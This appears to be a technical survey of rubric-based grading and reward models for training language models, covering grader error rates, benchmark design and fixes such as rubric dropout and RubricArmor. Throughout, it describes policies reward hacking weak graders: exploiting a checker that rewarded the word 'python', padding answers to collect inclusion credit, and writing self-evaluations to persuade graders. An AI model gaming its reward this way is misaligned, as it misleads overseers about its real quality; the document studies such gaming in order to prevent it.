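A grader makes a false positive error when it marks a criterion as met but the answer doesn't meet it, and a false negative error when it marks a criterion as unmet but the answer does meet it. Mahmoud and colleagues measured both kinds of error for several possible graders on answers to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts. They treated the majority vote of three frontier models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, as correct.

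| Grader | False positives, medicine | False negatives, medicine | False positives, science | False negatives, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 5.0% | 4.5% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

The percentages are shares of all verdicts, so the chance that the grader wrongly credits an unmet criterion is higher than the percentages themselves. If answers fail 70% of the criteria, a figure of 10.3% means the grader credits about 15% of the failed ones.

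The two kinds of error affect training differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty graders, many of them on tasks with answer keys. If a grader wrongly accepts a share $\rho^+$ of bad answers and wrongly rejects a share $\rho^-$ of good ones, and does so at random, the average reward gap between good and bad answers shrinks by the factor

$$1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

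The factor is about 0.5 for a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong mathematics answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Random errors of this kind mostly slow learning. In one cited experiment, a model trained with rewards reversed on 40% of questions still scored 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the reversals.

False positives do much more damage when a policy can produce them reliably. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Training on it cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. A low error rate on a fixed set of answers therefore does not ensure that a grader will be reliable in training, since the policy may learn to write the few kinds of answer that the grader gets wrong. The grader's accuracy can also fall as the policy improves. In another study in the review, the share of wrong answers that a grader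 caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger.

### How wrong credits grow during training

To measure this for rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct four times, using a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) in each of two domains, medicine and science. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. A panel of three frontier judges graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training, so any gap between the training reward and the panel's reward comes from the grader.

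They tested each policy every 25 training steps on 300 held-out prompts. A criterion counts as newly credited if the training grader credits it now but didn't at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of newly credited weight that the panel rejects unanimously:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum w\,N\,U}{\sum w\,N}$$

Here $N$ is 1 for a newly credited criterion and $U$ is 1 for one that all three panel judges reject. If a policy gains credit for criteria with weights 5, 3 and 2, and the panel rejects only the one with weight 3, the rate is 30%. Counting only new credits excludes errors the grader already made on the starting model.

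| Domain | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Late in the medical run with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the newly rewarded weight was for things that the panel judged missing from the answers. The training reward kept rising while the panel's reward levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues could also detect this stall without a panel, from the policy's own probabilities. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, graded by another model: the policy trained with the weak grader rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%, while the policy trained with the strong grader reached 31.9% and finished at 31.6%. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same growth in wrong credits under the weak grader.

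Mahmoud and colleagues consider their rates lower bounds because a credit counts as wrong only if every panel judge rejects it. This assumes that unanimous rejections are correct. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong grader agreed with the experts about as well as the panel's members did. Some of the 15–28% under the strong grader may therefore reflect disagreement over borderline criteria. The large rise under the weak grader is harder to explain this way because the starting rate already includes that grader's initial disagreements with the panel.

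### Three kinds of grading failure

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe the logic of each failure in one sentence, then had a smaller model sort the descriptions, which fell into three kinds. The table illustrates each kind with invented criteria for the diabetes question.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | What the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
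| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | Names three warning signs and explains each | A list of three signs without explanations |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Says not to stop prescribed medicine without asking a doctor | "Work closely with your doctor" |
| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the HbA1c test reflects average blood sugar over two to three months | "HbA1c is an important blood test" |

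The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the failures are a general weakness of checking criteria with a language model. However, the same models described and sorted every case, which may make the two graders' errors look more alike than they are.

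Rubric writers can prevent some of these failures. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones removes the opportunity for partial credit, and stating the exact fact leaves less room for a loose match. Under this experiment's grading instructions, one example is enough when a criterion lists examples after "such as", so a writer who wants three warning signs has to ask for at least three.

### Accurate grading of an incomplete rubric

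Better grading can't detect an error that the rubric leaves out. To separate grading errors from gaps in the rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the starting model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The three models on the judging panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

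The judges without a rubric rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Starting model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved completeness but made everything else worse. The overall rating fell more than twice as much with the weak grader as with the strong one.

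The size of the reversal depends partly on the judges' instructions. They were told to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a sensible standard for medical advice, but it counts against the long answers that the rubric encouraged. The reversal was also weaker on HealthBench conversations. When both kinds of judging produced a clear winner on these, the judges without a rubric preferred the starting model 57% of the time.

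Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% depends on avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing what a good answer should contain is easy, but no one can list every way it might mislead. The change in the policy is consistent with this explanation. After training, it met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while the figure for the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

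This evidence is correlational because no run varied only the balance of weights. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt through training and found that answers meeting more inclusion criteria were longer (a correlation of 0.53) and contained more false claims (0.20). Comparing answers to the same prompt rules out question difficulty as the explanation, but many things change together during training, and any of them could have made the answers worse. The share of claims that were false was not correlated with the number of inclusion criteria met, so answers that met more criteria contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The researchers also trained only one policy in each setting.

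### Adding criteria up or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the damage to the weighted sum, using controlled changes as evidence. Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on separate physician-written criteria, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. One of these criteria is whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the policy wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

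Cutting the answers by 42% did not restore appropriateness, although length had seemed the most likely cause of the loss. Two changes to the scoring method did help, without any change to the wording of the criteria. Grouping the criteria, and counting a group only when an answer met every criterion in it, recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%, which fits the earlier finding of Gunjal and colleagues that implicit aggregation works best. Adding up separate verdicts therefore causes some of the loss in medicine. Most of the loss remained after either change, so the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues describe may still account for much of it.

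The diabetes rubric shows how grouping changes the incentive. Suppose one group, with a total weight of 9, requires the reply to recommend a doctor and not to promise a cure. A second group, with a weight of 5, requires both the explanation and the disclaimer. The cure-promising reply with the disclaimer now scores 5/14 instead of 10/14. The honest reply that only recommends a doctor still scores 9/14, so it now ranks higher.

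The effect of rubric training on answer quality varies by field. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both usually preferred the untrained model in medicine but almost always preferred the trained one in writing. They disagreed in science. Extra material probably does less harm in a story than in a reply to a worried parent, who needs to find the one urgent instruction.

### Negative criteria

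An obvious remedy for an error the rubric doesn't penalize is to add a criterion against it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested the incentive before any training by editing 300 medical answers and scoring them again. Under the ordinary weighted sum, recommending a needless high-risk test raised the reward by 0.3 points, because no criterion forbade it. The study's own method, ProRubric, groups the criteria and ends each group with a failure clause, a condition that cancels the whole group's credit. With these clauses, the same edit lowered the reward by 5.8 points.

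Policies trained with ProRubric scored 36.8 for appropriateness, compared with 26.0 for the weighted sum, and also scored higher on HealthBench. An 8-billion-parameter policy improved from 29.5 to 45.8. But the smaller policy was still well below the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric also rewrites and groups the criteria, so its gain can't be attributed to the failure clauses alone.

In ProRubric, the judge gives one verdict for each group of criteria, so each group is in effect a long compound criterion. In experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, the most common failure was giving partial credit for compound criteria, and a judge that does this would undo the benefit of grouping. Checking each criterion separately and combining the verdicts with a program should be safer, though this requires more verdicts per answer.

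Negative criteria also cover only errors that someone has thought of, so a fixed list won't cover tricks that models find later. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a case in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to convince the grader, and the developers responded by adding criteria against this.

### Updating the rubric during training

A developer can instead add criteria as new faults appear. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), also from Scale AI, compares the current policy's answers with those of a reference policy during training and derives new criteria from the differences. This improved results on general benchmarks and on questions with expert-written rubrics by up to 8% over training on fixed rubrics. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the policy's errors to revise criteria and reweight groups of criteria, while keeping the original rubric's intended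 requirements.

Updating a rubric can correct for faults that its writer did not foresee, but only after the policy has started to produce them. The new criteria may also repeat the old imbalance. In the 2025 study, they often concerned transparency, practicality, organisation and reasoning, and a policy can satisfy a criterion about organisation with headings alone. Changing the rubric makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because a score of 0.7 late in the run may not indicate the same quality as 0.7 at the start. The developer needs a fixed test to see whether the policy is improving.

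### Leaving out criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rubric unchanged but scores each training step on a random subset of its criteria. If a policy opens every answer with a bulleted summary to satisfy "well-organized", it gets no reward for doing so on steps that omit that criterion. Within a step, the method scores all answers to a prompt on the same criteria. Otherwise, an answer that promised a cure could beat an honest one just because its subset left out the penalty for such promises. Each subset has at least three criteria, and tests use the full rubric.

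Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropping a fraction $f$ of the criteria multiplies an answer's average advantage by $1-f$ and adds random variation with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is the answer's verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict. Suppose two answers are equally far ahead of their group, one through a single criterion of weight 5 and the other through five criteria of weight 1. The variance is five times as large for the first answer, so a policy gets a less steady signal from a trick that satisfies one heavy criterion than from broad improvement. The same holds for a heavy criterion that is essential and honestly met, and the researchers treat the argument as motivation and not as an established explanation.

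Every 20 training steps, the training judge (gpt-4o-mini) and a stronger gold judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) grade the policy's answers to prompts from a benchmark outside the training data. The gold judge costs 20 times as much, which is affordable for occasional tests but not for grading every training answer. The researchers track the gap between the two scores and the share of criteria that only the training judge accepts. A bias that grows as the answers change could make the gold score fall while the training judge's score rises, but a constant bias in either judge would only shift that judge's curve up or down.

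Without dropout, the gold score of the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The table gives average gold scores over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy and domain | No dropout | About 30% dropped | About 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
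| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping about 60% of the criteria in medicine lowered the score slightly, probably because the remaining ones no longer covered what matters. POW3R, which gives more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differ, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

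Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. But the run without dropout had peaked at 67.5, well above the 57.4 that the dropout run scored late in training. A developer who can use the gold judge to find the peak would therefore gain more by stopping there. Dropout is most useful when the developer can't tell where the peak is.

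Nearly all these figures come from single training runs, but scores can vary between runs. When Yang, Guo and colleagues twice trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with half the criteria dropped, one run scored 26.2 and the other 23.1, no better than the 23.2 without dropout. The consistent gains in science are more convincing than any single medical result.

Many rubrics state the same requirement more than once. If two criteria both require numbered sections, dropping each criterion independently with probability one half removes both only a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, which removes both half the time. It scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in the main comparisons, but the largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where ordinary dropout scored higher in the other pair of runs.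 Neither version adds missing criteria, so errors that the rubric doesn't cover still go unpenalised.

### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor looks for missing criteria before a policy can exploit them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, give the example of a question about the capital of France. An answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks from a rubric that checks only the name of the capital. RubricArmor searches for such answers and repairs the rubric in a loop:

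1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes the fault.
2. The grader checks that the answer does get full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is present and serious.
4. A repair model revises the rubric, and the grader confirms that the faulty answer now loses marks.
5. A reviewer model checks that the revision covers the fault and preserves the other valid criteria.

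The loop runs for at most seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. It sharpens existing criteria more than it adds new ones. On one benchmark, the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria.

The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer, and to 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers with no deliberate fault. An actual bad answer lets the system check that the fault is real and that the repair works.

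Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 user queries with each set of rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that controlled for length or style. Its policies also had the highest average scores on difficult HealthBench conversations, although the training queries were general. The researchers call this indirect evidence of less reward hacking, since they did not track a gold score during training. Even the unrepaired rubrics mostly improved the policies on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the two benchmarks that compare their answers with another model's, so the results don't show that RubricArmor would prevent the reversal that Mahmoud and colleagues saw in medicine.

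The method makes many model calls for each prompt, but only once, before training. By default, the same model also serves as the attacker, the quality judge, the repairer and the reviewer. If that model has wrongly learned that people with type 2 diabetes never need insulin, it is unlikely to attack the rubric with this claim or to recognise it as a fault.

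## Reading reward-model benchmarks

A developer choosing between reward models usually starts with their scores on a public benchmark, a fixed set of prompts with answers of known quality. The score is the share of prompts for which the reward model ranks the better answer first. Running a benchmark takes far less compute than training, so developers want the score to predict how training will turn out. Whether it does depends on which answers the reward model had to compare and how the developer will use the model's rewards.

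### How RewardBench 2 builds and scores an item

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts, most with one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model scores each answer separately and passes only if the right answer scores highest. Random guessing gets 25%, compared with 50% on a test with two answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real chatbot users, which keeps them separate from the tests researchers later use on trained policies.

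The prompts fall into six domains. The last two columns show the accuracy of the leading scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge.

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with a wrong answer | Skywork 8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains a factual error | 84.6% | 75.5% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | It breaks an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" | 66.3% | 61.9% |
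| Mathematics | 183 | The solution is incorrect | 77.6% | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | It helps when it should refuse, or the reverse | 96.7% | 88.1% |
| Focus | 495 | It drifts away from the question | 98.4% | 80.5% |
| Ties | 102 | It lies outside a set of equally correct answers | 81.2% | 81.1% |
| Average | | | 84.1% | 79.5% |

The Ties prompts have several correct answers, as in "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. Suppose it gives "red" 5.0, "green" 4.6 and "brown" 3.0. "Green" is 1.6 above "brown" and only 0.4 below "red", so the model meets both conditions. If "red" scored 9.0, the ranking would still be right, but training would mostly teach the policy to say "red".

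The leading scalar model has only 8 billion parameters, yet it scored above every judge in the 2025 results. The best judge, the 72-billion-parameter LMUnit, reached 82.1%. Malik and colleagues tried two prompting methods for each general-purpose judge and reported the better result, which slightly favours the judges. However, these judges date from 2025, and newer ones may well score higher. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Skywork model as the leader. It also reports biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy across the five reward models tested, including this one, so a reward model with the highest average score can still be biased.

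### Style against substance

Many older benchmarks took the better answer from a strong model and the worse one from a weak model, so a reward model could do well by recognising the strong model's style. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) largely removed this clue by having GPT-4o write both answers, except for harmful replies, which came from an uncensored model. They prepared each answer in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

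Comparing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three normal comparisons, both answers have the same style. The more detailed or more heavily formatted answer is the right one in the three easy comparisons and the wrong one in the three hard comparisons.

In one example, a reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it false, and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

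The reward model with the best average in 2024, an earlier Skywork model, scored 89.0% on easy comparisons and 74.7% on normal ones. On hard comparisons, where the wrong answer has the richer style, it scored 46.6%, slightly worse than chance. It scored 28.4% on hard comparisons in mathematics and 30.7% on those in code.

A high hard score can also come from the opposite bias. Among the top twenty models, SOLAR-10.7B had the highest hard score, 69.4%, but also the lowest easy score, 57.5%. A preference for short, plain answers would produce this pattern. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits.

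*BIASREDUCER*, by Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), reports results on RM-Bench's hard split and two newer sets, JudgeBiasBench and Arena-StyleConflict. JudgeBiasBench includes answers rewritten to vary a superficial quality. The researchers used seven of its subsets: length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. They built Arena-StyleConflict from votes on Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. It contains 1,000 pairs in which the voter preferred an answer over one that was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The answers are unedited, so the set tests naturally occurring conflicts between style and preference.

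| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBiasBench | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2, 1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% | 22.9% |
| InternLM2, 7B | 58.3% | 57.8% | 50.7% |
| GRM, 8B | 50.9% | 70.1% | 34.1% |
| GRM, 3B | 48.9% | 70.1% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral, 7B | 44.6% | 63.2% | 20.3% |

These are the best unmodified scores among the five fairly small models in that study, not records for the whole field. The ranking changes from column to column. The small Skywork model leads on the first two sets but is second to last on the Arena pairs, while InternLM2 leads on the Arena pairs and is last on JudgeBiasBench. A model's resistance to one kind of style bias is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to another.

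The Arena scores need careful reading because the set contains only pairs in which the shorter answer won. A reward model can score 100% by always preferring the shorter answer, or 0% by always preferring the longer one, without judging quality. Selecting pairs by the vote can also raise the share of mistaken votes. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs, and voters pick the worse answer 20% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 380 pairs, 240 correctly and 140 by mistake. A reward model that always picked the better answer would score only 63% on those 380 pairs.

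### Tests of subjective writing

None of these sets tests whether a reward model can choose between two good stories. RewardBench 2's Focus domain includes writing requests, but its wrong answers fail to do what the user asked. Malik and colleagues chose questions of accuracy because preference pairs build someone's taste into the target.

*Beyond Correctness* tests reward models on pairs of creative texts, and models that reasoned did much better than scalar ones. On RewardBench 2, by contrast, a small scalar model outscored several much larger judges. This is probably because a scalar model can learn to recognise an off-topic answer, whereas comparing two competent stories takes more interpretation. A developer training a model to write fiction should therefore give more weight to *Beyond Correctness* than to the overall RewardBench 2 ranking.

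Disagreement among readers also limits how high a reward model can score on subjective pairs. If each reader agrees with the majority 75% of the time, a reward model that always picks the majority's favourite will match a single reader's choice only 75% of the time. A score of 72% would then be close to the best possible, although it would be mediocre on a mathematics test. To interpret such a score, a developer needs to know how often the readers agreed.

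### Benchmark scores and trained policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use. For best-of-N sampling, one policy generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests covering mathematics, code, factual questions and instruction-following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each prompt. The models' benchmark scores had a linear correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. Of the benchmark's domains, Factuality was the best single predictor of that quality.

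Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers used PPO to train the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores were associated with weaker policies. But among well-matched reward models with scores from 49.8% to 68.5%, the trained policies all had about the same nine-task average, close to the 60.3 that DPO reached and above the untrained policy's 54.1.

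A mismatch between the reward model and the policy mattered more. Results dropped significantly when the two had different starting models, even from the same broader family, as when a Llama Instruct reward model trained a Tulu policy. They also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those in the PPO run. Several top-scoring reward models were mismatched in this way and often did not improve the policy. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

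Because the PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, they don't show which reward models would have led to reward hacking if training had continued. Most of the final tests have checkable answers, so it is unclear how well the benchmark predicts the quality of essays or advice.

Other comparisons with reinforcement learning are no more encouraging. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and policy results, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench. The RM-Bench correlation comes from only four reward models and is not statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07), though their summary calls it strong. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, the original RewardBench score correlated negatively with results after training.

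*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar reversal. Its reward comes from a judge that uses a checklist for each prompt. On the original RewardBench, this judge scored 80.7% on difficult chat, 71.4% on safety and 88.5% on reasoning, while a specialised 27-billion-parameter reward model from Skywork scored 89.9%, 93.0% and 98.1%. The paper nevertheless concludes that checklists are better for training. It tests policies on instruction-following, which checklists suit particularly well, so the result may not carry over to safety, where the judge scored lowest.

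A likely explanation is that the benchmark and the training run involve different answers. A single accuracy figure can leave out errors that strongly affect a policy. In Yixin Liu and colleagues' experiment, judges whose agreement with the gold judge was almost the same led to opposite outcomes.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score differences. Two reward models that rank every pair of answers the same way have identical benchmark accuracy, even if the better answer scores 0.1 points higher under one and 2.0 points higher under the other. At $\beta=0.5$, the tilt formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by $e^{0.2}$, or about 1.2, under the first model and by $e^{4}$, or about 55, under the second. If the policy starts by writing each answer half the time, the ideal trained policy writes the better one 55% of the time under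 the first model and 98% under the second.

The difference also affects the speed of training. Let $p$ be the probability of the better answer and $\Delta$ its lead. If a single adjustable number $\theta$ sets the log-odds of that answer, the average reward rises with $\theta$ at the rate

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

At $p=0.5$, this is 0.025 for the first model and 0.5 for the second, so the first step is 20 times smaller. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to language models. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt:

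$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The variance is low when the answers the policy is likely to write receive nearly the same score, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. Razin, Wang and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise either the proxy reward or the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the average variance to the power $-1/3$. In the example, the variances are 0.0025 and 1, a ratio of 400, so this lower limit is about 7.4 times higher for the first model. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small steps, which real training only approximates.

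They also prove that training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training it with an almost completely inaccurate one. The accurate model might separate only answers that the policy almost never produces, while the inaccurate one gives a very high score to one good answer that the policy does produce. This proof uses a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every possible answer.

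To test the theory, they trained the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average score of the others. Unlike GRPO, it does not divide by the standard deviation. A strong reward model served as the true reward, and they trained the proxies on that model's preferences over answers written by the policy, answers from a public dataset, or a mixture of the two. The table gives some of the results, with all scores on a common scale.

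| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all training pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with its gaps compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose significantly more slowly with the compressed reward than with less accurate proxies. During the first couple of passes through the data, one proxy raised true quality faster than the true reward itself did. The gain in true quality after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.51 with accuracy on the dataset's answers, and 0.94 with a combination of the two. These figures come from a handful of rewards, one of which was constructed to be accurate but slow, so they don't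 mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

Accuracy becomes more important as training continues. With the proxies, true quality levelled off sooner and sometimes fell. Proxies that were accurate on the dataset's answers but not on the policy's own trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every starting policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but not in true quality. Which of the four worked best also depended on the starting policy, and no single leaderboard can show this.

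A developer can't fix low variance by multiplying all the scores by the same number. Razin, Wang and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that doing so did not change the trends, and suggest that it amplifies the noise in the estimated gradient as well as the signal. GRPO rescales scores automatically, so the two reward models in the example would produce identical advantages if their scores were exact. But random errors of 0.1 points would often reverse the first model's ranking and rarely the second's.

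Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-N results much better than it predicted PPO results.

### What to read off a benchmark report

For non-verifiable tasks, the hard split is more informative than the average, if the report also gives the easy split. The method of averaging can change the result a lot. Liu, Yao and colleagues give InternLM2 a hard score of 45.1%, while Liu, Miao and colleagues give it 58.3%. The first study weights chat, code, mathematics and safety equally. The second weights every comparison equally, so mathematics and safety count for more because they have more prompts. With equal weights for the four categories, the second study's results average 46.9%, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the weighting. On chat alone, the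 score was 19.1%.

The report should also name the models that wrote the answers. If they differ from the policy, the developer can sample several answers from the policy to a few hundred of its own training prompts, have people rank some of them, and measure accuracy and variance on those prompts. The developer needs to repeat the measurement as the policy's answers change. The difficulty of the prompts matters too. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 0.6% of correct answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter, a problem that an average over easy benchmark prompts would hide.

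The correct answers in a benchmark depend on who or what labelled them. In RewardBench 2, programs checked whether responses followed precise instructions, and people verified every mathematics item. For factuality, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate, and the researchers only spot-checked the results. Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi report an estimate that nine frontier models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

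Finally, differences in score need comparing with sampling error, the variation that comes from testing on a limited number of prompts. For an accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent prompts, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

The Skywork model scores 66.3% on 160 precise-instruction prompts, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Its overall score is 84.1%, with a standard error of about 1.1 points if the Ties score behaves roughly like an accuracy. It leads second-placed LMUnit by 2.0 points overall. If the two results are treated as independent, the standard error of this difference is about 1.5 points, so the order of the top two is uncertain. Both models answered the same prompts, so comparing them prompt by prompt would probably give a more precise estimate of the difference. On the 1,000 Arena pairs, InternLM2 leads the small Skywork model by 28 points, which is far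 too large a gap to be sampling error.

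## Testing a reward model for specific biases

A benchmark average shows how often a reward model picks the better answer, but not which features bias its scores. To test whether a model over-rewards a feature such as length or agreement, a developer needs to compare its scores for answers that differ only in that feature. Fein and colleagues built tests of this kind for length, hedging, answer position and sycophancy, and added a correlational test for the writing style of particular language models.

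They tested five reward models. Three come from the Skywork V2 series: the RewardBench 2 leader, built on Llama 3.1 8B, and two built on Qwen3, with 8 billion and 0.6 billion parameters. The fourth, from AllenAI, is also built on Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth is an older OpenAssistant model from 2023, built on the language model DeBERTa.

### Changing one feature at a time

The procedure has four steps:

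1. Write two versions of an answer that differ only in the feature being tested.
2. State in advance how an unbiased reward model would score them.
3. Score both versions for a large number of prompts.
4. Report the difference with an interval that shows the sampling error.

The second step, deciding before the test which scores would count as unbiased, is easy to skip. It matters because the right result is not always a tie. A correct answer that begins "I'm not entirely sure" may deserve a slightly lower score than the same answer without the hedge, but it should still score higher than a wrong answer. A developer who sets the standard only after seeing the scores can explain away almost any gap.

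Raw score differences are also not comparable across reward models. On RewardBench 2, the average gap between a right and a wrong answer is 10.7 points for the larger Qwen-based Skywork model and 2.8 points for the AllenAI model. A one-point bonus for length would be about a tenth of that gap for the Skywork model and over a third for the AllenAI model. Researchers therefore usually report how often a ranking changes, or Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

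For the interval, suppose a reward model compares a correct answer with a wrong one on 1,000 questions, first with a short version of the correct answer and then with a long one. (The counts are invented.) It ranks the correct answer higher both times on 620 questions, only with the short version on 180, only with the long version on 60, and neither time on 140. Its accuracy is 80% with short answers and 68% with long ones. Only the 240 questions where the result changed contribute to the 12-point gap. If $b$ is 180, $c$ is 60 and $n$ is 1,000, the standard error of the gap is

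$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,}$$

or 1.5 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 15 points. Treating the two accuracies as independent would give a standard error of 1.9 points, so using the same questions twice makes the test more precise.

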